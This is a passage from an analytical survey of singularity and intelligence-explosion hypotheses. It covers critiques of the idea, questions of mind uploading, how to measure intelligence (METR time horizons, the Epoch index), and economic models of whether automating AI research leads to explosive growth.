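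Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti gave a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. They treated general intelligence as a large set of processes, many of which nobody had begun to study. Suppose researchers know of ten processes and have brought machines to 90 per cent of the ideal in each, so that intelligence looks 90 per cent complete. If they then discover ten more that machines can't perform at all, the figure falls to 45 per cent, and they also have to work out how the new processes interact with the old. This described AI reasonably well in 2012, when most programs did one task, but it is less convincing for language models, which acquire many abilities from the same training.

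The charge of meaninglessness is most nearly true of the strong reading of Vinge's event horizon, which allows no checkable forecasts, and of the metasystem transition, which has no agreed measure. For the other hypotheses, it applies more to the word "singularity" than to what they claim. Hanson has used the word for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends, including the Industrial Revolution. Eliminativists compare him to Humpty Dumpty in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who makes words mean whatever he likes, and suggest that he use the longer phrase instead.

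Eliminativists give good advice when they suggest dropping the word "singularity", because a forecast that output will grow by 20 per cent a year means the same without it. For the same reason, dropping the word doesn't refute any forecast, and eliminativists accept that superhuman machines could still arrive.

### The charge of faith

Fideism is the view that faith is independent of reason or even opposed to it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Fideism*). In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) argued that believers in a singularity are fideists. They developed the charge with Paul Bello in the 2012 volume edited by Eden and colleagues. There they compare the singularity to the miracles of Christianity, since both are important events that are distant in time and that nobody can observe now. They think a person could rationally believe in such an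 event by deducing it from premises that are certain or by having enough evidence to make it probable, and that believers in a singularity have done neither.

Their logical argument attacks Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI. It uses the idea of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that works in single steps and gives an answer only if it stops. Mathematicians have also defined infinite-time Turing machines, which can complete infinitely many steps and so solve problems that no ordinary computer can. The argument runs:

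1. Suppose that human minds have the power of infinite-time Turing machines.
2. Suppose that AI systems are ordinary Turing machines.
3. Suppose that an ordinary Turing machine could also carry out the process by which people build AI.
4. Then AI can never reach the human level.

These suppositions could all be true together, so Chalmers's premise isn't certain. His conclusion depends on that premise, so it isn't certain either.

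This proves very little, because no forecast about technology is certain. The futurist Michael Anissimov replied that decades of cognitive science support the ordinary view of the brain, and that the alternative mostly reflects a wish to see humans as exceptional. Step 4 is also less damaging than it looks. An ordinary computer can in principle reproduce any finite list of answers, and a person gives only a finite number in a lifetime. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so a machine might match people by his measure even if human minds had infinite powers.

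The complaint about evidence is more serious. The Bringsjords and Bello searched believers' writings for an account of how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence, and found none. They suspected that believers were confusing intelligence with processing speed and access to data. Vinge replied that a machine whose conversation people could not tell from a person's, but which ran much faster, would be a specific enough goal. He added that planners rarely have proofs or controlled experiments, and again recommended scenarios and warning signs. Someone who uses these and changes their mind when the signs fail to appear is not relying on faith, though someone who is sure of a date whatever happens before it may well be.

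Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* traces the belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. Even if he is right, the origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is true. John Danaher, writing for IEET, observes that people who compare the singularity to religion usually seem to mean it as an insult.

### Surviving as software

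The comparison fits the promise of immortality best. In *AI's New Promise*, Proudfoot and Copeland (2012) describe futurists who expect a computer to run a person's mind after the body dies, and superhuman AIs to resurrect people who died too early. They call the idea "almost entirely conjecture", because nobody knows which details of a brain a scan would have to capture, or whether the brain works by computation.

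Even a perfect copy might not be the same person. In *Heavenly Computation*, Proudfoot (2016) attributes to Kurzweil and others a view called patternism, which holds that an upload is you if and only if it has the same pattern as your brain. If Anna dies and a company starts two copies with her pattern, patternism implies that both are Anna, and therefore that they are the same person as each other. But the copies could live in different countries and do different jobs, and one person can't lead two separate lives at once. Futurists can't dismiss duplication as a rare accident, because they recommend making backups.

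Kurzweil has proposed a test in which a judge tries to distinguish the upload from the original person. Proudfoot and Copeland answer that an actor who had studied Kurzweil for ten years could be uploaded and pass the test as him. Proudfoot thinks futurists might avoid the contradiction with fuzzy logic, in which statements such as "that upload is Anna" can be true to a degree. She therefore argues that they have not justified their confidence in survival, not that survival is impossible. She also objects to their hope that superhuman AIs will save everyone out of gratitude, curiosity or kindness, because it attributes human attitudes to very different minds.

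Heylighen replied that scientists don't care about fine distinctions of identity, because no observation depends on them. He is right about the growth hypotheses, since Hanson's emulated workers would produce the same output whether or not they were the people whose brains had been scanned. But the distinction matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to let a company destroy her brain to scan it. She couldn't find out by experiment whether the upload would be her, because it would claim to be her either way.

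### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked leading researchers to study the long-term effects of their work. AAAI's published remit for the study included the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence, guidelines for research, and policies to constrain autonomous systems. One group examined radical outcomes, another nearer-term problems, and a third ethics and law. The groups met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

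Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The panel's first group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". But some panelists evidently thought the concept should be refined rather than abandoned, since they recommended research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, which would make it easier to judge how likely and dangerous each was.

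The interim report contains no probabilities and few reasons, so it is evidence of what experts believed rather than an argument. Many of them were somewhat disappointed with progress in AI at the time. Selman recalled in his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that within about five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. Much of this progress came from neural networks, which many researchers had earlier given up on. The panel's scepticism is therefore better evidence of the state of AI in 2009 than of what machines could eventually do.

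In a later AAAI survey, published in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up the approaches of the time would produce general intelligence, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. This result concerns only one route to human-level AI and doesn't show whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

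### What would refute each variety

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would show it to be false. Eden and colleagues tried to meet this standard by restating the singularity hypothesis as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture". Their three-part definition helps because, once a quantity is named, observations could show that it is not accelerating.

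An example from physics also helps defend models that reach infinity. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate infinite energy at short wavelengths. The infinity arose because the theory didn't account for light coming in separate packets of energy. Sornette similarly reads the infinity in a growth curve as a sign that some force missing from the model will change the pattern.

That reading is testable, but it predicts little, because the change can be as undramatic as the fall in birth rates after which population stopped following von Foerster's hyperbola. An infinity in a model is a reason to look for the force the model omits, but it isn't evidence that this force will cause a discontinuity.

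| Variety | What would count against it | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | AI does most AI research, but progress doesn't speed up, or soon levels off | Within years of that point for Forethought's software loop, decades for Chalmers's argument |
| Accelerating change | No human-level AI, or computing per dollar doubles ever more slowly | End of 2029 for human-level AI, 2045 for Kurzweil's singularity |
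| Event horizon | No superhuman mind, or people forecast its world about as well as they forecast earlier periods | 2030 for Vinge's arrival date, but only afterwards for the forecasts |
| Economic singularity | Machines can do nearly all jobs, but growth stays far below 20% a year | About 2100 for Hanson's new growth mode, 2120 for the end of Nordhaus's range |
| Posthuman singularity | Enhanced people are no better at enhancing people | 2045 for Kurzweil, no date for Pearce |
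| Emulation economy | Other AI takes over most human jobs first | Before the first human emulation |
| Complexity crisis | Growth continues without a change of regime | 2062, the end of Johansen and Sornette's range |
| Metasystem transition and social explosion | Unclear, because neither has an agreed measure | No date |

Most of the dates are for the arrival of a machine, not for what happens next. Good's argument was not weakened when his date of 2000 passed, because the date was not one of its premises. The claim that superintelligence will arrive some day can be confirmed but never refuted, because it gives no date.

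Researchers can often test a hypothesis's mechanism before its predicted date, as they could with birth rates for von Foerster's forecast. For the intelligence explosion, they can check whether AI research speeds up as machines do more of it, without waiting for a superintelligence.

Exceptions can still make a hypothesis immune to such tests. After hearing Chalmers present his argument in a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the IEET website that the phrase "absent defeaters" reduces it to the claim that something is true unless something proves it isn't. This is too harsh, because Chalmers's paper sorts the defeaters into kinds, but the phrase still leaves room for excuses after a failed forecast. Listing the permitted exceptions in advance would prevent this. For example, a ban on AI research might be a permitted exception, while a discovery that better designs had become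 too hard to find would refute the hypothesis.

### Preparing for something uncertain

A hypothesis doesn't have to be probable to affect a plan. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect. If an event has a 2 per cent chance of happening, and preparation would halve the harm, it is worth spending up to 1 per cent of that harm on preparing. This reasoning fails when someone calls the harm infinite, because any chance above zero then justifies any expense, and every imaginable catastrophe would get equal priority in the budget. Planners therefore still need evidence for the probability and a measure that would help.

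MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue for preparation from a weaker claim than Good's. They think that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, even if it never entered a loop of self-improvement. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.
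2. The research effort that AI can supply grows about 25-fold a year. Running a model of given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold.
3. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, which they think likely within two decades, total effort will grow at nearly the rate for AI.
4. A century of progress in a decade requires total effort to rise about 600-fold over that decade, after allowing for ideas that get harder to find and researchers who duplicate one another's work.

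In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing, software improves without a feedback loop, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. Research effort would still be about 10 million times larger after ten years. That is a thousand times the requirement, even after they raise it to a 10,000-fold increase to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

The margin is less reassuring than it looks, because the allowance for experiments is a guess. Adding researchers doesn't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the overall pace is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance enough to make up for slower fields. But if mathematics made a century's worth of progress while medicine and energy advanced at their old pace, human life would change much less than one would expect from the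 average.

The case for acting early assumes that human decisions would not speed up as much as technology. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast, the United States would have dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after launching the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Treaties, elections and training take years, so people would have to begin many of them before the acceleration.

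MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that some problems can't be left for a superintelligence to solve, even one that shares human aims. A small group might use less capable AI to seize power before one is built. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will be ahead. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the future's resources to a one in five chance of all of them, but whichever country won the race would no longer have a reason to share.

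Several of their proposals, such as making it easier for governments to use AI advice and building tools that check facts and arguments, would be useful even if progress were much slower. The main practical advantage of the weaker claim is that planners can act on it without first deciding whether growth will be exponential or singular.

Critics think the stronger claim distorts priorities. Eliminativists regard work on the singularity as an escapist distraction from real problems. Horvitz and Selman made the point more moderately, reporting that futurists and the public dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the problems of systems already in use. Their panel's nearer-term concerns included privacy, machines that can't explain their reasoning, and malicious software that learns about its victims, all of which deserved attention whether or not an intelligence explosion was coming. MacAskill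 and Moorhouse worry instead that people who expect either disaster or a superintelligence that solves everything will neglect the problems in between.

The stronger claim matters most when a precaution has serious drawbacks. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Semafor, the United States and China would cooperate under the plan on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, argues that people can enjoy the benefits of growth only if they avoid the risks. But a pause would also postpone medical and economic benefits, so a slight chance of a dangerous superintelligence may not justify it. Justifying a delay until 2040 requires evidence that such a system could arrive well before then and that the extra years would make it safer.

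## Is intelligence a quantity that can explode?

The claim that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate requires a scale for measuring intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* includes the lack of an agreed scale in its summary of the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objections to the singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, splits this objection into two problems. People have to agree on what intelligence is so that they can rank systems by it. They also have to assign numbers to the ranking so that "twice as intelligent" means something.

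Temperature shows why a ranking isn't enough. A day at 20°C is warmer than one at 10°C, but it isn't twice as warm. On the Kelvin scale, which has a physical reason for starting at absolute zero, it is only 3.5 per cent warmer. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, finds little discussion or agreement about which scale would be the natural one for AI.

### What would be growing

By 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. They defined it themselves as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) uses the mathematical version of this definition, which gives every agent a score between 0 and 1. The score is the agent's expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with more weight on simpler ones. Deep Blue would score badly because it could only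 play chess.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, another AI researcher, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. He thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure. If two programs become equally good at a new game, one after playing it ten times and the other after ten million, the quick learner is far more intelligent by his definition, provided that it didn't start with more knowledge of the game. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests therefore use puzzles that are easy for people but hard to solve by memory or brute force.

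If each new model were more skilled only because its developers had used more training data, intelligence would rise by Hutter's definition but not by Chollet's. This difference matters less to Good's argument than it seems, because a machine that is superb at designing machines could start the loop even if it had learned that skill inefficiently.

Chollet's definition partly solves the problem of assigning numbers, since a program that learns a task from half as many examples is twice as efficient at that task. A single score would still require some way to combine examples, computing power and built-in knowledge, and to weigh one task against another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that tests based on the definition may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only correct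 one.

### Faster is not the same as more intelligent

Hutter asked what an explosion would look like to those inside it and to those watching. He imagined a society of minds in a simulated world, running on computers that keep getting faster. If the minds and their surroundings both run a thousand times as fast, the inhabitants notice no change in their own world, but the world outside seems to slow down. If the speed rises hyperbolically, they experience infinite time by their own clocks before a fixed date outside, without necessarily becoming more intelligent.

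People outside would see the society speed up. For a while they could record it and replay it in slow motion, falling further behind, until their equipment was too slow to record it. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise, so an advanced society might look like noise to them. He concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from inside or outside.

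This conclusion is too strong, because people could still judge the society by what it produced. In Hutter's own scenario, the insiders supply blueprints for better computers. Engineers who couldn't follow the reasoning behind a blueprint could still build the computer and test it.

AI researchers would also work in a world that did not speed up with them. Hutter also considers this case, in which a faster agent has more time to think about each observation and so should make better decisions. But there may be a limit to how much it can learn by thinking longer about the same information. In a laboratory, extra speed could therefore look like extra intelligence until the researchers had to wait for new experimental results.

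### A ceiling on intelligence

If noughts and crosses were the only activity in the world, a program that played it perfectly would have the highest possible intelligence, and a faster computer would add nothing. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end. That search is far too long for any existing computer, so chess programs can approach perfect play but not reach it.

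Hutter's definition puts a similar ceiling on intelligence in general, so infinite intelligence is impossible by that measure. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that would make the best possible decision in any situation if it had infinite computing power. No real computer can calculate AIXI's choices, so real machines could only approach its score.

However, the result depends on the scale. Suppose perfect chess counts as an intelligence of 1, and a program improves steadily, so that its intelligence I equals t at time t. It reaches 1 at time 1, and nothing explodes. If we measure the same program by 1/(1 − I), its score is 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99. The score grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at time 1, although the program plays the same moves. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because each small step on it seems to be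 only a small gain in intelligence.

A ceiling on intelligence doesn't rule out a break in history. Hutter thinks people are probably very far below the ceiling, though he can't rule out that they are already close to it. He also suggests that a tiny advantage near the top could decide which agents survive or hold power, as a fraction of a second can decide a race, but he admits that the analogy is weak. Chess programs give it some support, since their skill has a finite ceiling and the best human players still have no realistic chance against them.

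### Logarithms and infinities

Ord worked out which claims about growth depend on the choice of scale. As in the dispute about chess ratings, progress that is exponential on one scale is linear on the logarithm of that scale. Whether growth is super-exponential can also depend on the scale, because if a measure grows doubly exponentially, its logarithm grows only exponentially.

Taking the logarithm of a measure can't remove a finite-time singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. Ord calls two measures "similar" when neither can grow without bound unless the other does. If one measure has a singularity, every similar measure has one at the same date. Researchers looking for a singularity can therefore use either a measure or its logarithm.

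A measure with a maximum is different. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which is how long a machine runs, on average, before something goes wrong. Suppose an AI system does one-hour tasks and gets 10 per cent of them wrong, and its developers reduce this failure rate by one percentage point a month. The mean time between failures, in hours, is 1 divided by the failure rate.

| Month | Tasks done correctly | Mean time between failures | Logarithm of that time (base 10) |
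|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours | 1 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours | 1.3 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 hours | 2 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 hours | 3 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite | Infinite |

The mean time between failures follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite in month 10. Its logarithm also becomes infinite that month, while the share of tasks done correctly rises in a straight line to 100 per cent. Perfect reliability is rare but possible, and a system that achieved it on these tasks might be unable to do anything else.

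Physicists distinguish a coordinate singularity, which comes from how they describe a system, from an essential singularity, which remains however they describe it. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from his coordinates, whereas the infinity at the centre remained in any coordinates. Ord applies the same distinction to AI. The infinity in month 10 is a coordinate singularity, because it disappears when someone measures reliability instead.

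The comparison with physics is less helpful for identifying an essential singularity in intelligence. Physicists can calculate the curvature of space-time, which doesn't depend on their coordinates, but nobody has an equivalent for intelligence. A formula such as 1 − 1/A can convert any measure A that rises from 1 to infinity into one that rises from 0 to 1, so anyone who claims that an infinity is essential has to explain why one scale is better than the others. This is easy for chips or workers, since two chips are twice as many as one, but nobody could have infinitely many of either.

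Two measures can also diverge because one covers a narrower range of tasks. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not make a machine good at everything. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off on problems without such a check. A machine could then solve essentially every checkable problem and still be worse than people at other work.

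### METR's time horizon

METR measures the ability of AI systems in hours of human work, using a method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the tasks to an AI system and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

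GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long a system can work alone. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

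The horizon was doubling about every four months before METR's latest update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR found that an exponential curve matched the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. The research group Epoch AI found that growth in the horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024, but a switch from one exponential to a faster one is not evidence of a singularity.

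Doubling the time a task takes a person does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the systems hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily with longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A run of quick doublings in the length of task AI systems can complete could happen just because tasks in that range differ little in difficulty.

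The measure is least reliable for the most capable systems. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR (2026) had already reported that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

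The trend is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong author, allowed for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

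In November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with new evaluations that include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, Newsroom America reports, but models do worse at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam makes a related criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

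Ord thinks an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system could do METR's kind of task perfectly at any length. This is true if mistakes occur at a constant rate, because the 50 per cent horizon is then 0.69 times the mean time between failures, so one is infinite only if the other is. But if a system corrected its mistakes well enough to succeed at 60 per cent of tasks at every length, its 50 per cent horizon would be infinite even though it failed at the other 40 per cent. In either case, the system might still learn slowly or lack creativity, so the infinity would be a coordinate singularity.

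### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks, using at least four for each model, according to Epoch AI. It estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took both tests.

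The scale has no natural zero. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher, but that doesn't make it 15 per cent more capable, just as a day at 20°C isn't twice as warm as one at 10°C.

Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that pace, the best score rises by the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 every 17 months. In an earlier analysis, Epoch found that the pace had increased from about 8 points a year to about 15 after April 2024, but warned that scores from before 2023 were very uncertain.

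METR's exponential curve and Epoch AI's straight line describe much the same progress. Epoch compares the two by taking the logarithm of the time horizon, which puts it on a roughly linear scale. Whether AI is improving linearly or exponentially therefore depends on the scale, and the choice of scale needs a reason.

The same caution applies to claims that the speed of progress has doubled. On 5 November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Thomas explains in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that this figure compares points gained per year on Anthropic's own capability index, not the time its teams saved. An index that ranked the models in the same order but spaced the latest ones differently would give a different figure.

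Epoch's scores also have sizeable margins of error. Its estimate for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, is 136.6, with a 90 per cent interval from 133.0 to 138.0. That range equals about four months of progress. Scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds models and benchmarks and recalculates the index.

Benchmark scores stop at 100 per cent, but the index has no maximum. If a model got full marks on every benchmark, any sufficiently high index value would fit its results equally well. An infinite value would therefore mean only that Epoch had run out of questions hard enough to measure the model. This is again a coordinate singularity, and adding harder benchmarks would make the value finite.

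### Which hypotheses need a scale of intelligence

The version of the intelligence explosion that Thorstad attacks requires the strongest kind of scale, one with meaningful ratios, because it predicts machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Bostrom's equation and Chalmers's proportionality thesis also depend on ratios, whether of intelligence or of a narrower ability such as programming. Kurzweil's prediction of a billionfold gain in intelligence by 2045 does too, although his graph of computing per dollar does not depend on ratios of intelligence. Neither METR's time horizon nor Epoch's index can supply such ratios, because an hour of human work is not a unit of intelligence and the index has no true zero.

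Vinge's event horizon requires only that minds can be ranked by intelligence, since it begins with the first mind more intelligent than any person. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires no more than that, because people can compare the machine with the best human at each intellectual activity without adding up the results. Pearce's account of genetic enhancement requires more than a ranking if each round of editing is supposed to bring a larger gain than the last.

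Several hypotheses don't need a scale of intelligence. Hanson and Nordhaus measure output, and the emulation economy depends on the number and speed of its workers. Solomonoff's equations use the number of researchers and the price of computing. MacAskill and Moorhouse use research effort, while Forethought's account of the software loop uses research output and effective compute. Ord notes that models based on computing efficiency describe an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence. Such models can't show that machines will become superintelligent, but they can predict very rapid progress.

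## Does self-improvement lead to a singularity or only to faster progress?

People who agree on what to measure still disagree about how it would grow once AI did the research. In a model, progress could reach infinity at a finite date, keep accelerating but stay finite at every date, or settle at a faster but steady pace. Most recent work starts from an economist's equation for how research produces ideas.

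### From Jones's equation to r

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers working at the same time produce only about 1.6 times as much. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. It is unrelated to the β in Aghion and colleagues' equation.

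If the number of researchers stays constant, any β above 0 makes the percentage growth rate fall as A rises. Jones explained the steady growth of the past by arguing that better technology had supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. If C is the available computing power, the number of AI researchers is L = C × A. Ord shows what happens when this replaces L in Jones's equation:

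dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power grows much more slowly than software improves, δC^λ is roughly a constant, k. The result is the standard growth equation:

dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β

Growth is singular when r is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β. Better software then adds researchers faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. The model already includes, as β, the falling research productivity that Thorstad documents in other fields, so this decline prevents a singularity only if β is at least as large as λ.

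The following table uses invented values of λ and β and assumes that the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

| λ | β | r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 months | 70 months | Month 93 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 12 months | 120 months | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 42 months | 242 months | Never |

In the first row, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 93 months. In the last row, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, but software still becomes 1,024 times as efficient in about 20 years.

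Ord considers this kind of model something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent instead of just cheaper to run. The model is conservative about what researchers would work on, but it is too optimistic in assuming that research needs nothing except researchers.

### Estimating r

Many researchers report the ratio λ/β instead of r. The ratio is the number of times technology doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. It is above 1 exactly when r is, but the values differ. In the first row of the table, the ratio is 1.4 and r is 1.2.

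Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied equations of this kind to AI in a 2025 paper for Forethought, and others have estimated the returns from past research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that earlier estimates give a substantial probability of a value above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But it calls the evidence highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models leave out important features of research. Whitfill and Wu also call the evidence imperfect and mixed. Forethought puts the probability that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent, and such evidence does not support a much more precise estimate.

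Better data of the same kind would still leave the date of a singularity uncertain. Suppose research effort has doubled every year while software efficiency has doubled 1.2 times a year. The ratio λ/β is then 1.2, which is above the threshold. But λ could be 0.6 and β 0.5, making r 1.1, or λ could be 0.3 and β 0.25, making r 1.05. Both pairs of values fit the same years of steady growth, but starting from the same growth rate, the singularity would take twice as long to arrive with the second pair.

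### Can researchers replace experiments?

AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If software improves but the number of chips stays the same, more researchers must share the same computing power. Whether this stops an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily firms can replace one with the other.

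Whitfill and Wu added this elasticity to Jones's equation. They assumed that AI could do everything a human AI researcher does and that only software could improve. In the notation used here, their conditions for explosive growth are:

| Elasticity | Condition | If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is larger than β | Met |
| Exactly 1 | λ, multiplied by labour's weight in research, is larger than β | Not met if the weight is one half |
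| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find | Not met |

When the elasticity is above 1, more researchers can make up for scarce computing power, for example by designing and choosing experiments more carefully. When it is below 1, the limited number of experiments caps research effort, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

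The estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is based on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that the two are good substitutes and that a shortage of chips need not prevent an explosion.

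The second version replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run on models nearly as large as its best ones. As those models grow, each experiment needs more computing power. That need grew so quickly that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

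| Sample or method | Elasticity with computing power | Elasticity with large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to reduce bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar to the main ones. That is true of the second column of estimates but not the first, where the estimate of 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold of 1 from the main result. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could also be below 1.

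The version with large experiments has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing power each company used for research. They relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as for training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so the data can't show how companies behaved when that number changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

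The first version has somewhat better data, but allowing for the size of training runs moved its estimate from 2.58 to about zero. That adjustment shouldn't change the estimate if the version describes research correctly. Both versions also use data from companies with at most a few thousand human researchers, so even a reliable estimate might not apply to millions of AI researchers sharing the same chips.

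The study is most useful for showing what the disagreement depends on. If a company can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, its chips can run a thousand times as many. One such improvement speeds up research but doesn't change the conditions in the first of these two tables. But if AI researchers kept learning from ever smaller experiments, the shortage might never stop them. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity directly, which would be much better evidence than another 27 observations.

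### Several loops together

A shortage of chips also matters less if AI can help design and produce more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* argued only qualitatively that its three feedback loops are stronger together. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues later worked out the mathematics in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), for a network of research fields in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive.

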